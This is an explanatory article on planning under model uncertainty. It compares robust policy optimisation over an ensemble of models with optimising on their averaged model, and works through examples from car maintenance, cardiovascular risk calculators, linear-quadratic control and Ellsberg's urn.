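# Robust policy optimisation over model ensembles and optimisation on averaged models

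## What is the difference between planning on an ensemble and planning on its average?

Robust policy optimisation over a model ensemble is a way to plan when several models of the same system are plausible and nobody knows which is right. A model describes how the system's state changes in response to actions and what rewards result. An ensemble is a set of these models, which may be weighted. The planner searches for a single policy, meaning a rule for choosing actions, and scores each candidate by running it separately in every model. The main alternative is to average the models into one and find the best policy for that.

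Planners in medicine, operations research and reinforcement learning (the branch of machine learning in which a program learns a policy from experience) all have to choose between planning on an ensemble of models and planning on its average. Averaging is easier because the standard methods for a single model then apply unchanged, but the two approaches can produce different policies. This difference is easy to miss because people use "the average" to mean both the merged model and a policy's mean score across the separate models.

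### States, actions and policies

The owner of an ageing car checks its condition once a year. This condition is the state, and it may be sound, worn or broken. She then chooses an action, either paying for a repair or leaving the car alone. Over the following year the car improves, stays the same or deteriorates, with probabilities that depend on its condition and her action. Her reward each year is the value of a working car minus the garage bill. "Repair it when it is worn, otherwise leave it" is a policy, and the return is the sum of the rewards over the years she plans for.

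A Markov decision process (MDP) describes this mathematically, using a set of states, a set of actions, a probability p(s′ | s, a) of moving to state s′ after action a in state s, a reward r(s, a), and a starting state or a distribution over starting states. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the present state and action. *Stochastic Dynamic Optimization Under Ambiguity* (Steimle, 2019) gives a similar example with an industrial machine instead of a car. Without repair, the machine drops one grade of quality with an average probability of 0.8 and holds its grade with probability 0.2. With repair, it rises a grade with probability 0.6, stays where it was with probability 0.1 and drops further with probability 0.3.

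Breakdowns are partly random, so the same policy earns different totals in different runs. Planners therefore usually compare expected returns, the mean over all the runs a model allows, and "the return of a policy in a model" normally means this expectation. For a single known MDP, there is always a best policy that is Markov, meaning it depends only on the current state and the time, and a planner can compute it by working backwards from the last step. Steimle proves that with several models, the best policy may also need to use the history, because earlier events can be evidence about which model is right.

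### Doubt about the model, and chance within it

Steimle uses a bet on a weighted coin to distinguish chance within a model from model uncertainty. Someone who knows the weighting can calculate the bet's expected value, even though the next toss is still a matter of chance. Someone who does not know the weighting faces model uncertainty as well, and cannot calculate that value. More tosses would gradually reveal the weighting but would not make the next toss predictable.

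Researchers use different terms for chance and for doubt about the model. Steimle calls them "uncertainty" and "ambiguity". *Risk-Sensitive and Robust Model-Based Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (Rigter, 2023) uses the terms common in machine learning, "aleatoric" for chance and "epistemic" for doubt that data can reduce. *Decision-making under model misspecification* (Ghirri, Marinacci and colleagues, 2026), which applies decision theory to climate policy, uses "risk" within a model and "ambiguity" across models, and adds "misspecification", the possibility that no model in the set is adequate. An ensemble can express risk and ambiguity but not misspecification, because no member represents the possibility that all of them are inadequate.

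The boundary between chance and model uncertainty is also less firm than the coin suggests. As *JUCAL* (2026) points out, an analyst can reduce apparent chance by measuring more. A breakdown that looks random to the owner may look predictable to a mechanic who has tested the oil. In ensembles of neural networks, researchers often treat disagreement between members as model uncertainty and the average spread within each member's prediction as chance. *Position* (2025) gathers evidence against taking this interpretation literally. In one set of experiments, measures meant for chance detected unfamiliar inputs about as well as measures meant for model uncertainty did, although unfamiliarity is supposed to count as model uncertainty. *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty* (2024) adds that the usual disagreement score only estimates how much uncertainty further data would remove, and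 that the estimate can be far off.

This criticism applies to learned ensembles, where disagreement between the models is only imperfect evidence of model uncertainty. It does not apply to an ensemble that someone has specified in full, because there, by construction, the weights represent model uncertainty and the transition probabilities represent chance.

Averaging turns all the uncertainty about which model is right into chance. Suppose a coin lands heads either 90 per cent of the time or 10 per cent of the time, and both are equally likely. The averaged model is a fair coin. It gives the correct odds for one toss, but it predicts a roughly even split over a long run of tosses, whereas the real coin would land mostly on one side.

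### Where ensembles come from

Some ensembles exist because studies disagree. Doctors deciding whether to prescribe drugs for blood pressure or cholesterol rely on calculators that estimate a patient's risk of a heart attack or stroke. Steimle built her main medical case on two well-established calculators that give conflicting estimates, one from the American College of Cardiology and American Heart Association and one from the Framingham Heart Study. Such conflicts can be large. *Impact of PREVENT Cardiovascular Risk Equations on Statin Eligibility by Subgroup* compares the pooled cohort equations with their proposed replacement, PREVENT, on the same 50,123 primary care patients. The mean ten-year risk was 7.5 per cent with the pooled cohort equations and 3.6 per cent with PREVENT. Among the 36,430 patients not already taking statins, switching to PREVENT cut eligibility for the drugs by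 78.2 per cent.

Follow-up data show errors in both risk calculators. In the cohort that *PREVENT and PCE Models for Estimating ASCVD Risk Stratified by Statin Exposure* examines, the pooled cohort equations overestimated risk in the population as a whole, while PREVENT underestimated it among people who had never taken statins. A planner with these two calculators has an ensemble of two models with different flaws.

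Ensembles can also come from limited data. Su and Petrik (2024), in *Solving Multi-Model MDPs by Coordinate Ascent and Dynamic Programming*, use Bayes' rule to combine a prior distribution over possible models with a fixed log of past transitions. The resulting posterior distribution gives more probability to models that fit the log, and a finite sample from it serves as the ensemble. Bootstrapping is a related but rougher method, in which the analyst draws many new datasets from the original one, with replacement, and fits a model to each. Reinforcement learning researchers do much the same when they train several neural networks on resampled data, so that the networks agree where data are plentiful and may differ where data are scarce.

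Engineers can also make an ensemble by varying a simulator's physics. In *EPOpt*, Rajeswaran, Ghotra and colleagues (2016) trained a simulated one-legged hopping robot across simulations with different torso mass, ground friction, joint damping and joint inertia. In one experiment, only the mass varied, following a bell curve with mean 6 and standard deviation 1.5. The policy never received any of these values as input.

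Su and Petrik list several ways to choose the weights, including expert judgement, Bayesian inference from data, and equal weighting where there is no reason to favour any model. Steimle adds that a planner may vary the weights to see how the recommended policy changes. Some planners set no weights and use only the set of models, which rules out any objective that needs an average.

### Five ways to score a policy

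The ensemble contains models m = 1, …, M, with weights λₘ that sum to one. Model m has transition probabilities pₘ and rewards rₘ. The return of policy π in model m, written Vₘ(π), is the expected sum of the rewards rₘ when actions follow π and transitions follow pₘ.

**Return in the averaged model.** The planner first merges the members:

p̄(s′ | s, a) = Σₘ λₘ pₘ(s′ | s, a)  and  r̄(s, a) = Σₘ λₘ rₘ(s, a).

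These define one new MDP, and V̄(π) is the return of π in it. In Steimle's terms, the mean value problem is to find the policy with the highest V̄.

**Average performance.** The planner evaluates π in each model separately and only then takes the mean:

A(π) = Σₘ λₘ Vₘ(π).

Steimle's name for maximising this is the weighted value problem.

V̄ and A use the same weights and the same models, but they are different quantities. Suppose two equally credible mechanics disagree about a worn car. One puts the chance of a breakdown in any year at 10 per cent, the other at 50. To compute V̄, the owner plans for a car with a 30 per cent chance of breaking down every year, which matches neither mechanic's estimate. To compute A, she follows her policy through all the years at 10 per cent, then through all the years at 50 per cent, and averages the two totals. The second calculation reflects the fact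 that if either mechanic is right, the same one is right every year. Rajeswaran and colleagues define average performance in this second way, drawing the simulator's parameters once at the start of a trajectory and keeping them fixed to the end.

Su and Petrik set out both formulas and treat the averaged model as the simplest approximation to the problem of maximising A. They want approximations because finding the Markov policy with the highest A is NP-hard, meaning that no known method is fast on every large instance, whereas the averaged model is an ordinary MDP.

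**Worst-case performance.** This is the return in whichever member treats the policy worst:

W(π) = minₘ Vₘ(π).

A policy's worst-case performance across the ensemble can be calculated without weighting the models. Ghirri and colleagues trace the criterion of maximising it to the statistician Abraham Wald. The model that gives the worst result can differ from one policy to the next, so a planner cannot in general pick the worst model beforehand and plan for that alone.

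**Conditional value at risk (CVaR).** For a chosen fraction ε, the planner ranks the models from worst to best for the policy in question, takes them from the bottom until their weights add up to ε (splitting the last one if necessary), and averages the returns over that portion. In symbols:

CVaR(π; ε) = max over y of { y − (1/ε) Σₘ λₘ max(0, y − Vₘ(π)) },

where the best y is the return at the cut-off. At ε = 1 this equals average performance, and for small enough ε it equals the worst case. Definitions in the literature differ in small ways. Rigter states CVaR for costs, so that the bad tail lies on the right, and Rajeswaran and colleagues leave out the division by ε, which does not change which policy is best. A more consequential choice is what to rank. The formula above ranks models by their expected returns, but the training procedure of Rajeswaran and colleagues ranks single simulated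 trajectories, so a run can land in the bad tail through ill luck in a benign model.

**Maximum regret.** Regret is the gap, in a given model, between the best achievable return and the return of the chosen policy. The score is the largest such gap:

G(π) = maxₘ [ max over π′ of Vₘ(π′) − Vₘ(π) ].

A planner who minimises G follows the minimax regret criterion. *Minimax Regret Optimisation for Robust Planning in Uncertain Markov Decision Processes* (Rigter, Lacerda and Hawes, 2020) uses this criterion to seek policies that are robust without being overly conservative. Like the worst-case criterion, it needs no weights.

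Except for the trajectory-ranking form of CVaR, all these scores use the expected return within each model, so they ignore how much returns vary by chance. As Rigter notes of the worst-case criterion, this suits a policy that will run many times in the same system, where good and bad luck even out. It is much less suitable for a single run with a small chance of catastrophe.

### Three actions and two models

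A problem with one decision is enough to show how most of the criteria differ. There are two equally likely models, and the planner must commit to one of three actions.

| Action | Payoff in model 1 | Payoff in model 2 | Mean | Worst case | Maximum regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | 10 | −4 | 3 | −4 | 6 |
| b | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 8 |
| c | 5 | 0 | 2.5 | 0 | 5 |

A planner who maximises the mean payoff chooses action a, which averages 3, compared with 2 for b and 2.5 for c. One who maximises the worst-case payoff chooses b, which yields 2 in both models. Regret is the shortfall from the best payoff in each model, which is 10 in model 1 (from a) and 2 in model 2 (from b). Action a has a regret of 0 in model 1 and 6 in model 2, b has 8 and 0, and c has 5 and 2. Minimax regret therefore selects c, whose maximum regret of 5 is the lowest, even though c is not the best action in either model.

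As ε grows, the action with the best CVaR changes from b to c at ε = 5/6, and from c to a at ε = 9/10. In this example, even a modest concern for the bad tail, such as averaging over the worst 80 per cent of cases, therefore rules out the action with the highest mean.

The policy with the highest mean depends on the weights. It changes to c if the weight on model 1 falls from 0.5 to 0.43, and to b if the weight falls below 0.4. The worst-case and regret choices do not change. *Average* regret is 3 for a, 4 for b and 3.5 for c, which ranks the policies in the same order as the mean. Su and Petrik show that the two rankings agree in general, because the best achievable return in each model does not depend on the policy being evaluated.

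In this example the averaged model and average performance agree. Merging the two models gives one model in which the actions pay 3, 2 and 2.5, exactly the means in the table. Battigalli, Cerreia-Vioglio and colleagues (2022), in *A framework for the analysis of self-confirming policies*, state the general identity for one-step choices. If action a leads to outcome s with probability pₘ(s | a) in model m, and the outcome is worth u(s), then

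Σₘ λₘ Σₛ pₘ(s | a) u(s) = Σₛ p̄(s | a) u(s).

For a single step, evaluating in each model and then averaging the results (the left side) gives the same value as evaluating in the averaged model (the right side), because each probability is used only once. A sequence of steps multiplies probabilities together, so the two values can differ, since the average of a product is not generally the product of the averages.

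So in a one-step problem, a planner who wants the highest mean loses nothing by merging the models, and any remaining disagreement is about attitude to risk. Choosing b over a gives up 1 unit of average payoff to rule out a loss of 4. Choosing c over a gives up half a unit to reduce the maximum regret from 6 to 5. Weighing these trade-offs still requires the separate models, because the merged payoffs of 3, 2 and 2.5 don't show the −4.

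## When does the averaged model give the right answer, and when does it mislead?

For a single decision, the averaged model gives each action the same expected payoff as the ensemble. Over several steps, the two still agree if the transition probabilities in different states are independent and the system never returns to a state it has left. If either condition fails, the averaged model can overstate or understate a policy's average performance across the ensemble, sometimes by enough to make the wrong policy look best.

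### The condition for exact agreement

The derivation uses the Bellman equation, which splits a policy's return into the first reward and everything that follows. Let Vₘ(s) be the policy's expected return in model m from state s onwards, let a be the action it takes in s, and suppose that the models agree on the rewards. Then

Vₘ(s) = r(s, a) + Σₛ′ pₘ(s′ | s, a) Vₘ(s′).

Now take the weighted mean of both sides over the models, writing E for that mean. The right side contains the mean of a product, which equals the product of the means plus a covariance. The covariance is positive when the two factors tend to be high in the same models, and negative when one tends to be high where the other is low. This gives

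E[V(s)] = r(s, a) + Σₛ′ { p̄(s′ | s, a) E[V(s′)] + Cov( p(s′ | s, a), V(s′) ) }.

If all the covariances are zero, E[V(s)], the average performance from s, satisfies the Bellman equation of the averaged model. Over a finite number of steps, that equation has only one solution, so E[V(s)] equals the policy's return in the averaged model.

*Model-Based Uncertainty in Value Functions* (Luis, Bottero and colleagues, 2023) states the two assumptions under which the covariances are zero. The first is that the transition probabilities in different states are independent, so learning those of one state would not change anyone's beliefs about another. The second is that no run visits the same state twice. V(s′) then depends only on the transition probabilities in states other than s. Since these are independent of p(s′ | s, a), V(s′) cannot covary with it. The extended version, *Model-Based Epistemic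 Variance of Values for Risk-Aware Policy Optimization* (2023), proves this as a lemma and adds the condition that the policy must not depend on which model is true.

The proof also shows when the averaged model can give the wrong answer. If the system can return to s, then V(s′) depends on p(s′ | s, a), because the run may use that probability again. If two states share an unknown parameter, V(s′) may depend on the parameter that also sets p(s′ | s, a). In both cases the covariance is generally not zero, and the averaged model leaves it out.

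To illustrate their theory, Luis and colleagues use two unknown probabilities in different states. One is 0.7 or 0.6 and the other is 0.5 or 0.4, giving four equally likely models, one for each combination. If only the high-high and low-low models remained, knowing one probability would determine the other, so they would no longer be independent. Ensembles of rival models tend to look like this smaller set. If the Framingham calculator is right about a patient at 50, it is probably right about the same patient at 60, and an ensemble of two calculators has no member that combines one calculator's estimates at 50 with the other's at 60. Independence is more plausible when an analyst estimates each state's probabilities separately, by counting what happened in that state. It is much less plausible for a neural network, because the same weights affect its predictions in many states.

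"Unrolling" a problem satisfies the ban on revisiting states, but the equality then holds only if the unknown probabilities are separate from one step to the next. O'Donoghue, Osband and colleagues (2017), in *The Uncertainty Bellman Equation and Exploration*, unroll a problem of H steps by replacing each state with H copies, one per step, so that "worn in year 1" and "worn in year 2" count as different states. For this reason Luis and colleagues call the no-revisiting assumption "non-restrictive". But if a worn car has the same chance of breaking down every year, all the copies of "worn" share one unknown probability, so the independence assumption fails.

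Averaging is safer when the models disagree only about rewards. A policy's return is the sum, over states, of expected visits multiplied by reward, so it is linear in the rewards. Mannor, Simester and colleagues (2007), in *Bias and Variance Approximation in Value Function Estimates*, note that errors in the rewards alone therefore cause no bias. If the models share the same transition probabilities, averaging their rewards gives every policy's average performance exactly, however often the system revisits states. The result can be inexact if the models that assign a high reward to a state are also those in which the system visits it more often.

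### Three attempts at a prize

Suppose an entrant gets three attempts at a task and wins a prize worth 1 if she succeeds at least once. She succeeds at every attempt in model A and fails at every attempt in model B, and the two models are equally likely. She wins only in A, so the average performance of entering is 0.5. In the averaged model, each attempt succeeds independently with probability 0.5, so her chance of winning is 1 − 0.5³ = 0.875.

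Suppose she can take a sure 0.7 instead. If she plans on the averaged model she will enter, and lose 0.2 on average by doing so. She would make the same mistake for any sure amount between 0.5 and 0.875. Below 0.5 or above 0.875 the averaged model still gives the wrong value for entering, but it leads to the right choice. (All this supposes that she must commit at the start; one attempt would be enough to show her which model is right.)

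The error reverses if the prize requires three successes in a row. Entering is still worth 0.5 on average, since she wins in A and loses in B, but the averaged model puts her chance at 0.5³ = 0.125. If offered a sure 0.3, she would take it and give up 0.2 on average.

The missing covariance accounts for both errors. Let p be the unknown success chance. In the first contest, with two attempts left, she either succeeds at once or fails, with probability 1 − p, and goes on to a last attempt worth p. Across the two models, 1 − p is high where p is low, and their covariance is −0.25. The correct value with two attempts left is 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.5 − 0.25 = 0.5, but the averaged model omits the last term and gives 0.75. With three attempts left, it omits another 0.25 and carries forward half of the earlier error, for a total error of 0.375. In the second contest, success leads to further attempts that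 are also likely to succeed, so the covariance is +0.25 and the averaged model's value is too low by the same 0.375.

As with the coin of unknown bias, averaging replaces uncertainty that persists across attempts with independent randomness at each attempt. A simulation that draws a new ensemble member at every step has the same effect. Three quarters of the runs in the averaged model mix successes with failures, which is impossible under either A or B. The averaged model therefore overestimates the value of trying again after a failure and underestimates the value of plans that need several successes in a row.

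A success chance of 0 or 1 in each model is an extreme case. The table shows the same two contests with milder disagreement between the models, always with a mean success chance of 0.5.

| Success chance in A and B | At least one success: average performance | At least one success: averaged model | Three in a row: average performance | Three in a row: averaged model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 0 | 0.5 | 0.875 | 0.5 | 0.125 |
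| 0.9 and 0.1 | 0.635 | 0.875 | 0.365 | 0.125 |
| 0.6 and 0.4 | 0.86 | 0.875 | 0.14 | 0.125 |

If the success chances are 0.5 + d and 0.5 − d, the averaged model's error is exactly 1.5d² in both contests, so halving the disagreement cuts the error to a quarter. When the alternative is a sure 0.7, the averaged model leads to the wrong choice only if the success chances are further apart than about 0.84 and 0.16.

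### A correction for small disagreement

Mannor and colleagues derived an approximation to what the averaged model leaves out when states recur. They assume that the transition probabilities in different states are independent, and they discount the future, so that a reward t steps ahead counts for γᵗ of its face value, where γ is a number below 1. They also give a Bayesian version, in their *Electronic Companion* (2007), in which the true transition probabilities are random and the planner knows their posterior mean. For a fixed policy,

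E[V] ≈ V̄ + γ² X Q V̄ + γ X B.

V̄ lists the policy's return in the averaged model from each starting state. X(k, s) is the expected number of visits to state s in the averaged model for a run that starts in k, with later visits discounted. In matrix form, X = (I − γP̄)⁻¹, where P̄ holds the mean transition probabilities under the policy.

Q contains the disagreement. Its entry for states s and s′ is

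Q(s, s′) = Σₖ Cov( p(s′ | s), p(k | s) ) X(k, s).

For each state s, QV̄ gives the covariance between how often the system will return to s and how valuable its next state is, both of which depend on where it goes when it leaves s. In a contest where the entrant can keep trying, failure returns her to the same point and leaves her worse off than success, so the covariance is negative and the averaged model is too optimistic. If the system can never return to s, the first quantity is zero in every model and the correction vanishes, as the agreement condition requires. The X in front of Q adds up these local corrections, weighted by how often the policy visits each state.

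The term with B has the same form, except that the immediate reward replaces the next state's value. If the reward depends only on the state and action, and not on the next state, B is zero because the transition probabilities out of a state sum to one, so their errors cancel. (The companion prints this term without the X, but the main article includes it and the derivation requires it.) The approximation omits products of three or more errors.

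The correction is less reliable when the models differ widely, as a small example shows. An entrant can keep trying until she succeeds, and receives a prize of 1 a step after the successful attempt, with γ = 0.9. If her success chance is 0.6 or 0.4 with equal probability, her average performance is 0.8132. The averaged model gives 0.8182, and the correction lowers this to 0.8133, removing nearly all the error. If her success chance is instead 1 or 0 with equal probability, her average performance is 0.45. The averaged model still gives 0.818, and the correction lowers this to 0.696, removing only about a third of the error.

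An earlier conference paper, *Bias and Variance in Value Function Estimation* (2004), justifies the approximation when the error in the transition matrix is smaller than (1 − γ)/γ. That allows an error of about 0.11 at γ = 0.9 but only 0.004 at γ = 0.996. The condition is cautious, since the case of 0.6 and 0.4 violates it under some matrix norms, but it shows why averaging becomes riskier as the planner looks further ahead and small errors have more opportunities to recur.

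Mannor and colleagues measured the gap on a mail-order clothing company's records, which covered 1.72 million customers and 164 million observations. Each customer was in one of 64 states, according to how recently, how often and how expensively they had bought. The researchers divided the customers into 250 groups, fitted a model to each group, and calculated the value of the company's existing mailing policy in every model. They compared the mean of these values with the policy's value in a model fitted to all the data, which should be close to the average of the 250 models. At a discount factor of 0.98, the mean across the groups was $28.65, and the value in the model fitted to all the data was $28.54. This gap of $0.11 was small compared with the standard deviation between groups, which was $0.97.

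A second experiment used 100 larger groups and varied the discount factor. The gap was 0.12 per cent of the policy's value at γ = 0.5, 0.42 per cent at 0.98 and 2.38 per cent at 0.996. The standard deviation was larger throughout, at 3.57, 3.33 and 5.26 per cent. This also follows from theory, because the gap shrinks in inverse proportion to the number of observations, while the standard deviation shrinks only in inverse proportion to the square root of that number.

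These results are reassuring for planners with plentiful data, but the models in the mailing study hardly disagreed. In the experiment with 250 groups, the mean error in a transition probability was about 0.0006. The study is therefore weak evidence about ensembles such as two rival risk calculators, whose disagreement does not shrink as the analyst adds more patients of the same kind.

Planners who fit a single model face the same issue, because that model is usually close to an average. Most model-based learning methods keep a single best estimate, which *Model-Based Bayesian Exploration* (2013) notes is often close to the Bayesian mean. For instance, when an analyst estimates transition probabilities by counting, the posterior mean differs from the observed frequencies only through the prior, which matters less as the counts grow.

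The correction can also help to choose a policy. *Bayesian Reinforcement Learning* (2016), a survey, describes how Delage and Mannor searched for the policy with the highest corrected return instead of the highest return in the averaged model. This search is harder because the corrected return can have several local peaks, and backward calculation no longer finds the best policy. In practice, global optimisation methods still found useful policies.

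Optimising adds an error that the formula does not cover. Mannor and colleagues give the example of two actions whose random rewards both average zero. A planner who estimates each reward from a sample and picks the action with the higher estimate will, on average, expect a reward above zero. The same happens with policies, because a search tends to pick those whose values were overestimated. They remedy this by choosing the policy with one part of the data and evaluating it with another.

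### Averaging parameters or predictions

Averaging transition probabilities at least gives the right probabilities for a single step. Two cheaper ways of merging models lose even that.

One way to average models is to average their parameters. An engineer with several estimates of a robot's mass might put the mean mass into one simulator. This can mislead because outcomes are rarely linear in the parameters. Suppose a car travelling at 10 metres per second brakes on a road whose friction coefficient is equally likely to be 0.2 or 0.8. Its stopping distance in metres is about 5 divided by the coefficient, so it stops in 25 metres if the road is slippery and 6.25 if it is dry. The mean of these distances is 15.6 metres, but a model that uses the mean friction of 0.5 predicts 10 metres.

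This is an instance of Jensen's inequality. When a function curves upwards, as stopping distance does when plotted against friction, its mean value is at least its value at the mean, and the inequality reverses when the function curves downwards. For a driver with 20 metres of clear road, the averaged transition probabilities correctly give a 50 per cent chance of a collision, while the simulator with mean friction shows a safe stop every time. Averaging parameters gives the right one-step probabilities only when the transition probabilities are linear in the parameters, as with the success chance in the prize contest, where the parameter is itself a probability.

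The second method averages point predictions: each model predicts a single next state, and the planner uses the mean. Suppose one model predicts an obstacle on the left of a corridor and another predicts it on the right. The mean prediction puts the obstacle in the centre, where neither model has it. A robot that plans on this prediction will steer to one side and hit the real obstacle half the time. If the planner averaged transition probabilities instead, it would treat left and right as equally likely, and the robot would drive safely through the centre.

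Luis and colleagues observe that the mean transition model remains random even when every member of the ensemble is deterministic. Averaging the predicted states instead discards the uncertainty about which member is right, so the planner gets a single prediction with no sign that the models disagreed.

### Linear systems with quadratic costs

In one important class of problems, planning on a point prediction is exactly right. Linear-quadratic control, a standard tool in engineering, deals with systems whose next state is a linear function of the present state and the control, and whose cost is quadratic in both. With a single state variable, the system is

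x′ = ax + bu + w,

where u is the control and w is random noise with mean zero and variance σ², drawn afresh at each step. The controller wants to keep x near zero without using too much control.

For these problems the future cost of being in state x is a multiple of x² plus a constant. Writing c for the multiple, the expected future cost after one step is

E[c(ax + bu + w)²] = c(ax + bu)² + cσ².

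The noise adds cσ² to the cost whatever the controller does, so the best control is the same as if w were always zero. This property, called certainty equivalence, means the planner can replace the random quantity with its mean and still find the best policy. The cost calculated this way is wrong, however, because it omits the constant cσ².

*Optimality of certainty equivalence in expected value problems for uncertain linear systems* (2014) proves that certainty equivalence still holds with limits on the control or the state if the planner looks only one step ahead. Over longer horizons, the result extends only to part of the state space.

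Engineers also use the term for the more ambitious approach of estimating the system itself and then treating the estimate as the truth. Mania, Tu and Recht (2019), in *Certainty Equivalence is Efficient for Linear Quadratic Control*, analysed how much this increases the cost when the dynamics, here a and b but in general two matrices, are fixed but unknown. If the estimates are within ε of the true matrices, and ε is small enough, the extra cost is at most proportional to ε². An error of ε in the model produces an error of roughly ε in the control rule, and because the cost is flat near the best rule, a small error in the rule raises the cost only in proportion to the square of that error.

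The earlier, robust method designs a controller to withstand errors in the model, and its bound on the extra cost is proportional to ε rather than ε². Estimation error typically falls as 1/√N, where N is the number of samples, so the guaranteed extra cost falls as 1/N for the simple method and as 1/√N for the robust one. Ignoring the uncertainty is therefore the better strategy when the estimate is good.

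That proviso matters because, as Mania and colleagues stress, ε must be much smaller for the simple controller than for the robust one before theory guarantees stability, meaning that the state will not grow without limit. Their bound also worsens much faster as the system becomes harder to control. The comparison uses upper bounds, which may be loose, but in earlier experiments the simple controller also did better with small errors and was more fragile with larger ones. The researchers conclude that robustness is important when uncertainty is moderate.

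Exact certainty equivalence fails when the dynamics are uncertain, because the uncertainty multiplies the control instead of being added to it. If b has mean b̄ and variance v, the expected square of the next state contains an extra term vu². Stronger control therefore makes the outcome less predictable, so a planner who accounts for the variance acts more gently than one who uses only b̄.

Even that may not be gentle enough if b is unknown but fixed. Suppose x′ = x + bu, and the cost is the sum of the squared states, with no penalty on control. The control's strength b is 0.8 with probability 0.9 and 2.8 with probability 0.1, so its mean is 1 and its variance is 0.36. A planner who uses the mean chooses u = −x, which would bring the state to zero in one step if b were 1. A planner who averages the transition probabilities chooses u ≈ −0.735x. That averaged model redraws b at every step,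 so an unlucky draw of 2.8 is usually followed by a draw of 0.8, and the expected squared state shrinks to about 26 per cent of its previous value at each step.

In the real system b never changes. If it is 2.8, the first rule multiplies the state by −1.8 at every step and the second by about −1.06, so under both rules the state alternates in sign and grows without limit. Each rule is optimal for its own averaged model, but its average total cost over an unlimited run is infinite. The milder rule u = −0.5x multiplies the state by 0.6 if b is 0.8 and by −0.4 if b is 2.8, so it is stable in both cases. Its average total cost is about 1.53 times the square of the starting state. In the likely case, where b is 0.8, that multiple is 1.56, compared with 1.04 for u = −x.

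## Why might a decision-maker want more than the best average result?

Evaluating a policy in each model separately avoids the errors of the averaged model, but the policy with the highest average performance may still do very badly in one of the models. Under the standard theory of rational choice, a planner should accept this and maximise average performance, using a single set of weights. Critics of the theory argue that she may reasonably be more cautious about doubtful weights than about known odds, and have proposed several rules that allow for this.

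### The case for averaging

The best-known argument for averaging comes from the statistician Leonard Savage's *The Foundations of Statistics* (1954). Savage started from people's preferences between acts, without assuming that they have probabilities in mind. An act fixes a payoff for each way the world might be. For a planner, the acts are policies and the ways the world might be are the models, so each row in the earlier table of three actions is an act.

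Daniel Ellsberg's 1961 article *Risk, Ambiguity, and the Savage Axioms* sets out Savage's main axioms of rational choice. A rational person can rank any two acts, and her rankings are transitive. She never picks an act when another is at least as good in every case and better in some. Which event she prefers to bet on does not depend on the size of the prize. Finally, if two acts have the same payoff in some event, the size of that payoff does not affect her choice between them. Savage called this last axiom the sure-thing principle.

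The principle has a simple rationale. Suppose two policies earn the same return in model 3. If model 3 is right, the planner has no reason to prefer either policy, and if it is wrong, their returns in it are irrelevant. Her choice should therefore depend only on the other models.

With a few more technical axioms, Savage proved that anyone who satisfies them all acts as if she gave each event a single probability and each outcome a utility, then maximised expected utility. Such a person can still be cautious. A planner whose utility is the square root of her payoff prefers a sure 25 to an even chance of 0 or 64, although the gamble has a mean of 32. But she must apply the same utility whether the even chance comes from a fair coin or from her doubt about two models. Savage's critics reject this equal treatment of chance and model uncertainty.

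Dominance also provides an argument for averaging. If the planner can randomise between policies, any policy that no other policy beats in every model has the highest average performance for at least one set of weights. In the table of three actions, c has the highest mean when the weight on model 1 is between 0.40 and 0.44. A planner who chooses c to minimise her maximum regret therefore acts as if she held weights in that range. An advocate of averaging can argue that she is already averaging and might as well defend her weights openly.

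Randomising between policies can improve the worst-case expected return. Suppose three policies have returns of (10, 0), (0, 10) and (4, 4) in two models. The third policy has the best worst case of the three, but no weighting of the models gives it the highest average. A fair coin toss between the first two has an expected return of 5 in both models.

This argument covers one choice at a time. For any single sensible choice, there are weights that explain it, but there may be no one set of weights that explains two choices made by the same person.

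### Ellsberg's urn

Ellsberg imagined an urn with 30 red balls and 60 that are black or yellow in an unknown proportion. Someone draws one ball at random. The table shows four bets and the range of each bet's expected payoff over all possible mixtures.

| Bet | Red | Black | Yellow | Lowest expected payoff | Highest expected payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| I | $100 | $0 | $0 | $33.33 | $33.33 |
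| II | $0 | $100 | $0 | $0 | $66.67 |
| III | $100 | $0 | $100 | $33.33 | $100 |
| IV | $0 | $100 | $100 | $66.67 | $66.67 |

According to Ellsberg, people very often prefer I to II and IV to III. The two pairs differ only in the payoff for yellow, which is the same for both bets within each pair, so these preferences violate the sure-thing principle. No probabilities can explain them, because preferring I to II implies that red is more likely than black, and preferring IV to III implies the opposite.

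The urn is an ensemble with one model for each possible mixture. If a planner gives black-heavy and yellow-heavy mixtures equal weight, I and II both average $33.33 and III and IV both average $66.67, so she is indifferent within each pair. But choosing the bet with the better worst case reproduces the common choices. Minimax regret does not, because the maximum regret is $33.33 for both bets in each pair.

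Ellsberg gathered these responses informally, though he cites a similar experiment by John Chipman that supported them. He was more interested in what people did after seeing that their choices conflicted with the axioms. Some, such as the economist Paul Samuelson, followed the axioms. Others, including Savage himself when Ellsberg last tested him, kept their original choices.

Ellsberg attributed these choices to ambiguity, which depends on the amount, type, reliability and "unanimity" of the available information. Ambiguity can be high even with plenty of evidence, if the evidence conflicts. For example, a doctor might judge the two conflicting heart-risk calculators equally credible and still feel that the resulting 50-50 weights are a poor basis for a decision.

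Many people choose this way, but that does not prove that they should. In *Is It Always Rational to Satisfy Savage's Axioms?*, Gilboa, Postlewaite and Schmeidler (2009) make the stronger claim that violating the axioms can be more rational than satisfying them. Without information, any choice of prior is arbitrary, and they consider it more rational to admit this than to pretend otherwise.

### Rules for a cautious planner

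Wald's rule of maximising worst-case performance ignores the weights, however good the evidence for them. Gilboa and Schmeidler (1986), in *Maxmin Expected Utility with a Non-Unique Prior*, developed a more flexible version in which the decision-maker holds a set of priors instead of one. Applied to an ensemble, the set Λ contains all the weightings that the planner takes seriously, and she picks the policy π that maximises

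min over λ in Λ of Σₘ λₘ Vₘ(π),

where Vₘ(π) is, as before, the policy's return in model m. If Λ contains a single weighting, this is average performance. If it contains every possible weighting, it is worst-case performance.

In the example with three actions, a planner who considers a range of weights on model 1 chooses a if the lowest weight is above 0.44, c if it is between 0.40 and 0.44, and b if it is below 0.40. Conditional value at risk works in the same way, because averaging over the worst fraction ε is equivalent to considering all weightings in which no model's weight exceeds λₘ/ε. Model 2's weight can rise from 0.5 to 0.56 at ε = 9/10 and to 0.6 at ε = 5/6, which is why the best action changed at those two values.

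Gilboa and Schmeidler derived their rule from axioms that are weaker than Savage's in one respect. The usual independence axiom requires that a decision-maker who prefers f to g still does so when both are mixed with any third act. Gilboa and Schmeidler require this only when the third act is constant, because mixing with any other act can provide a hedge. They also assume that decision-makers like hedges, so someone who is indifferent between two acts finds a mixture of them at least as good. In Ellsberg's urn, tossing a fair coin to decide between betting on black and betting on yellow gives a one-in-three chance of winning, however many of the balls are black.

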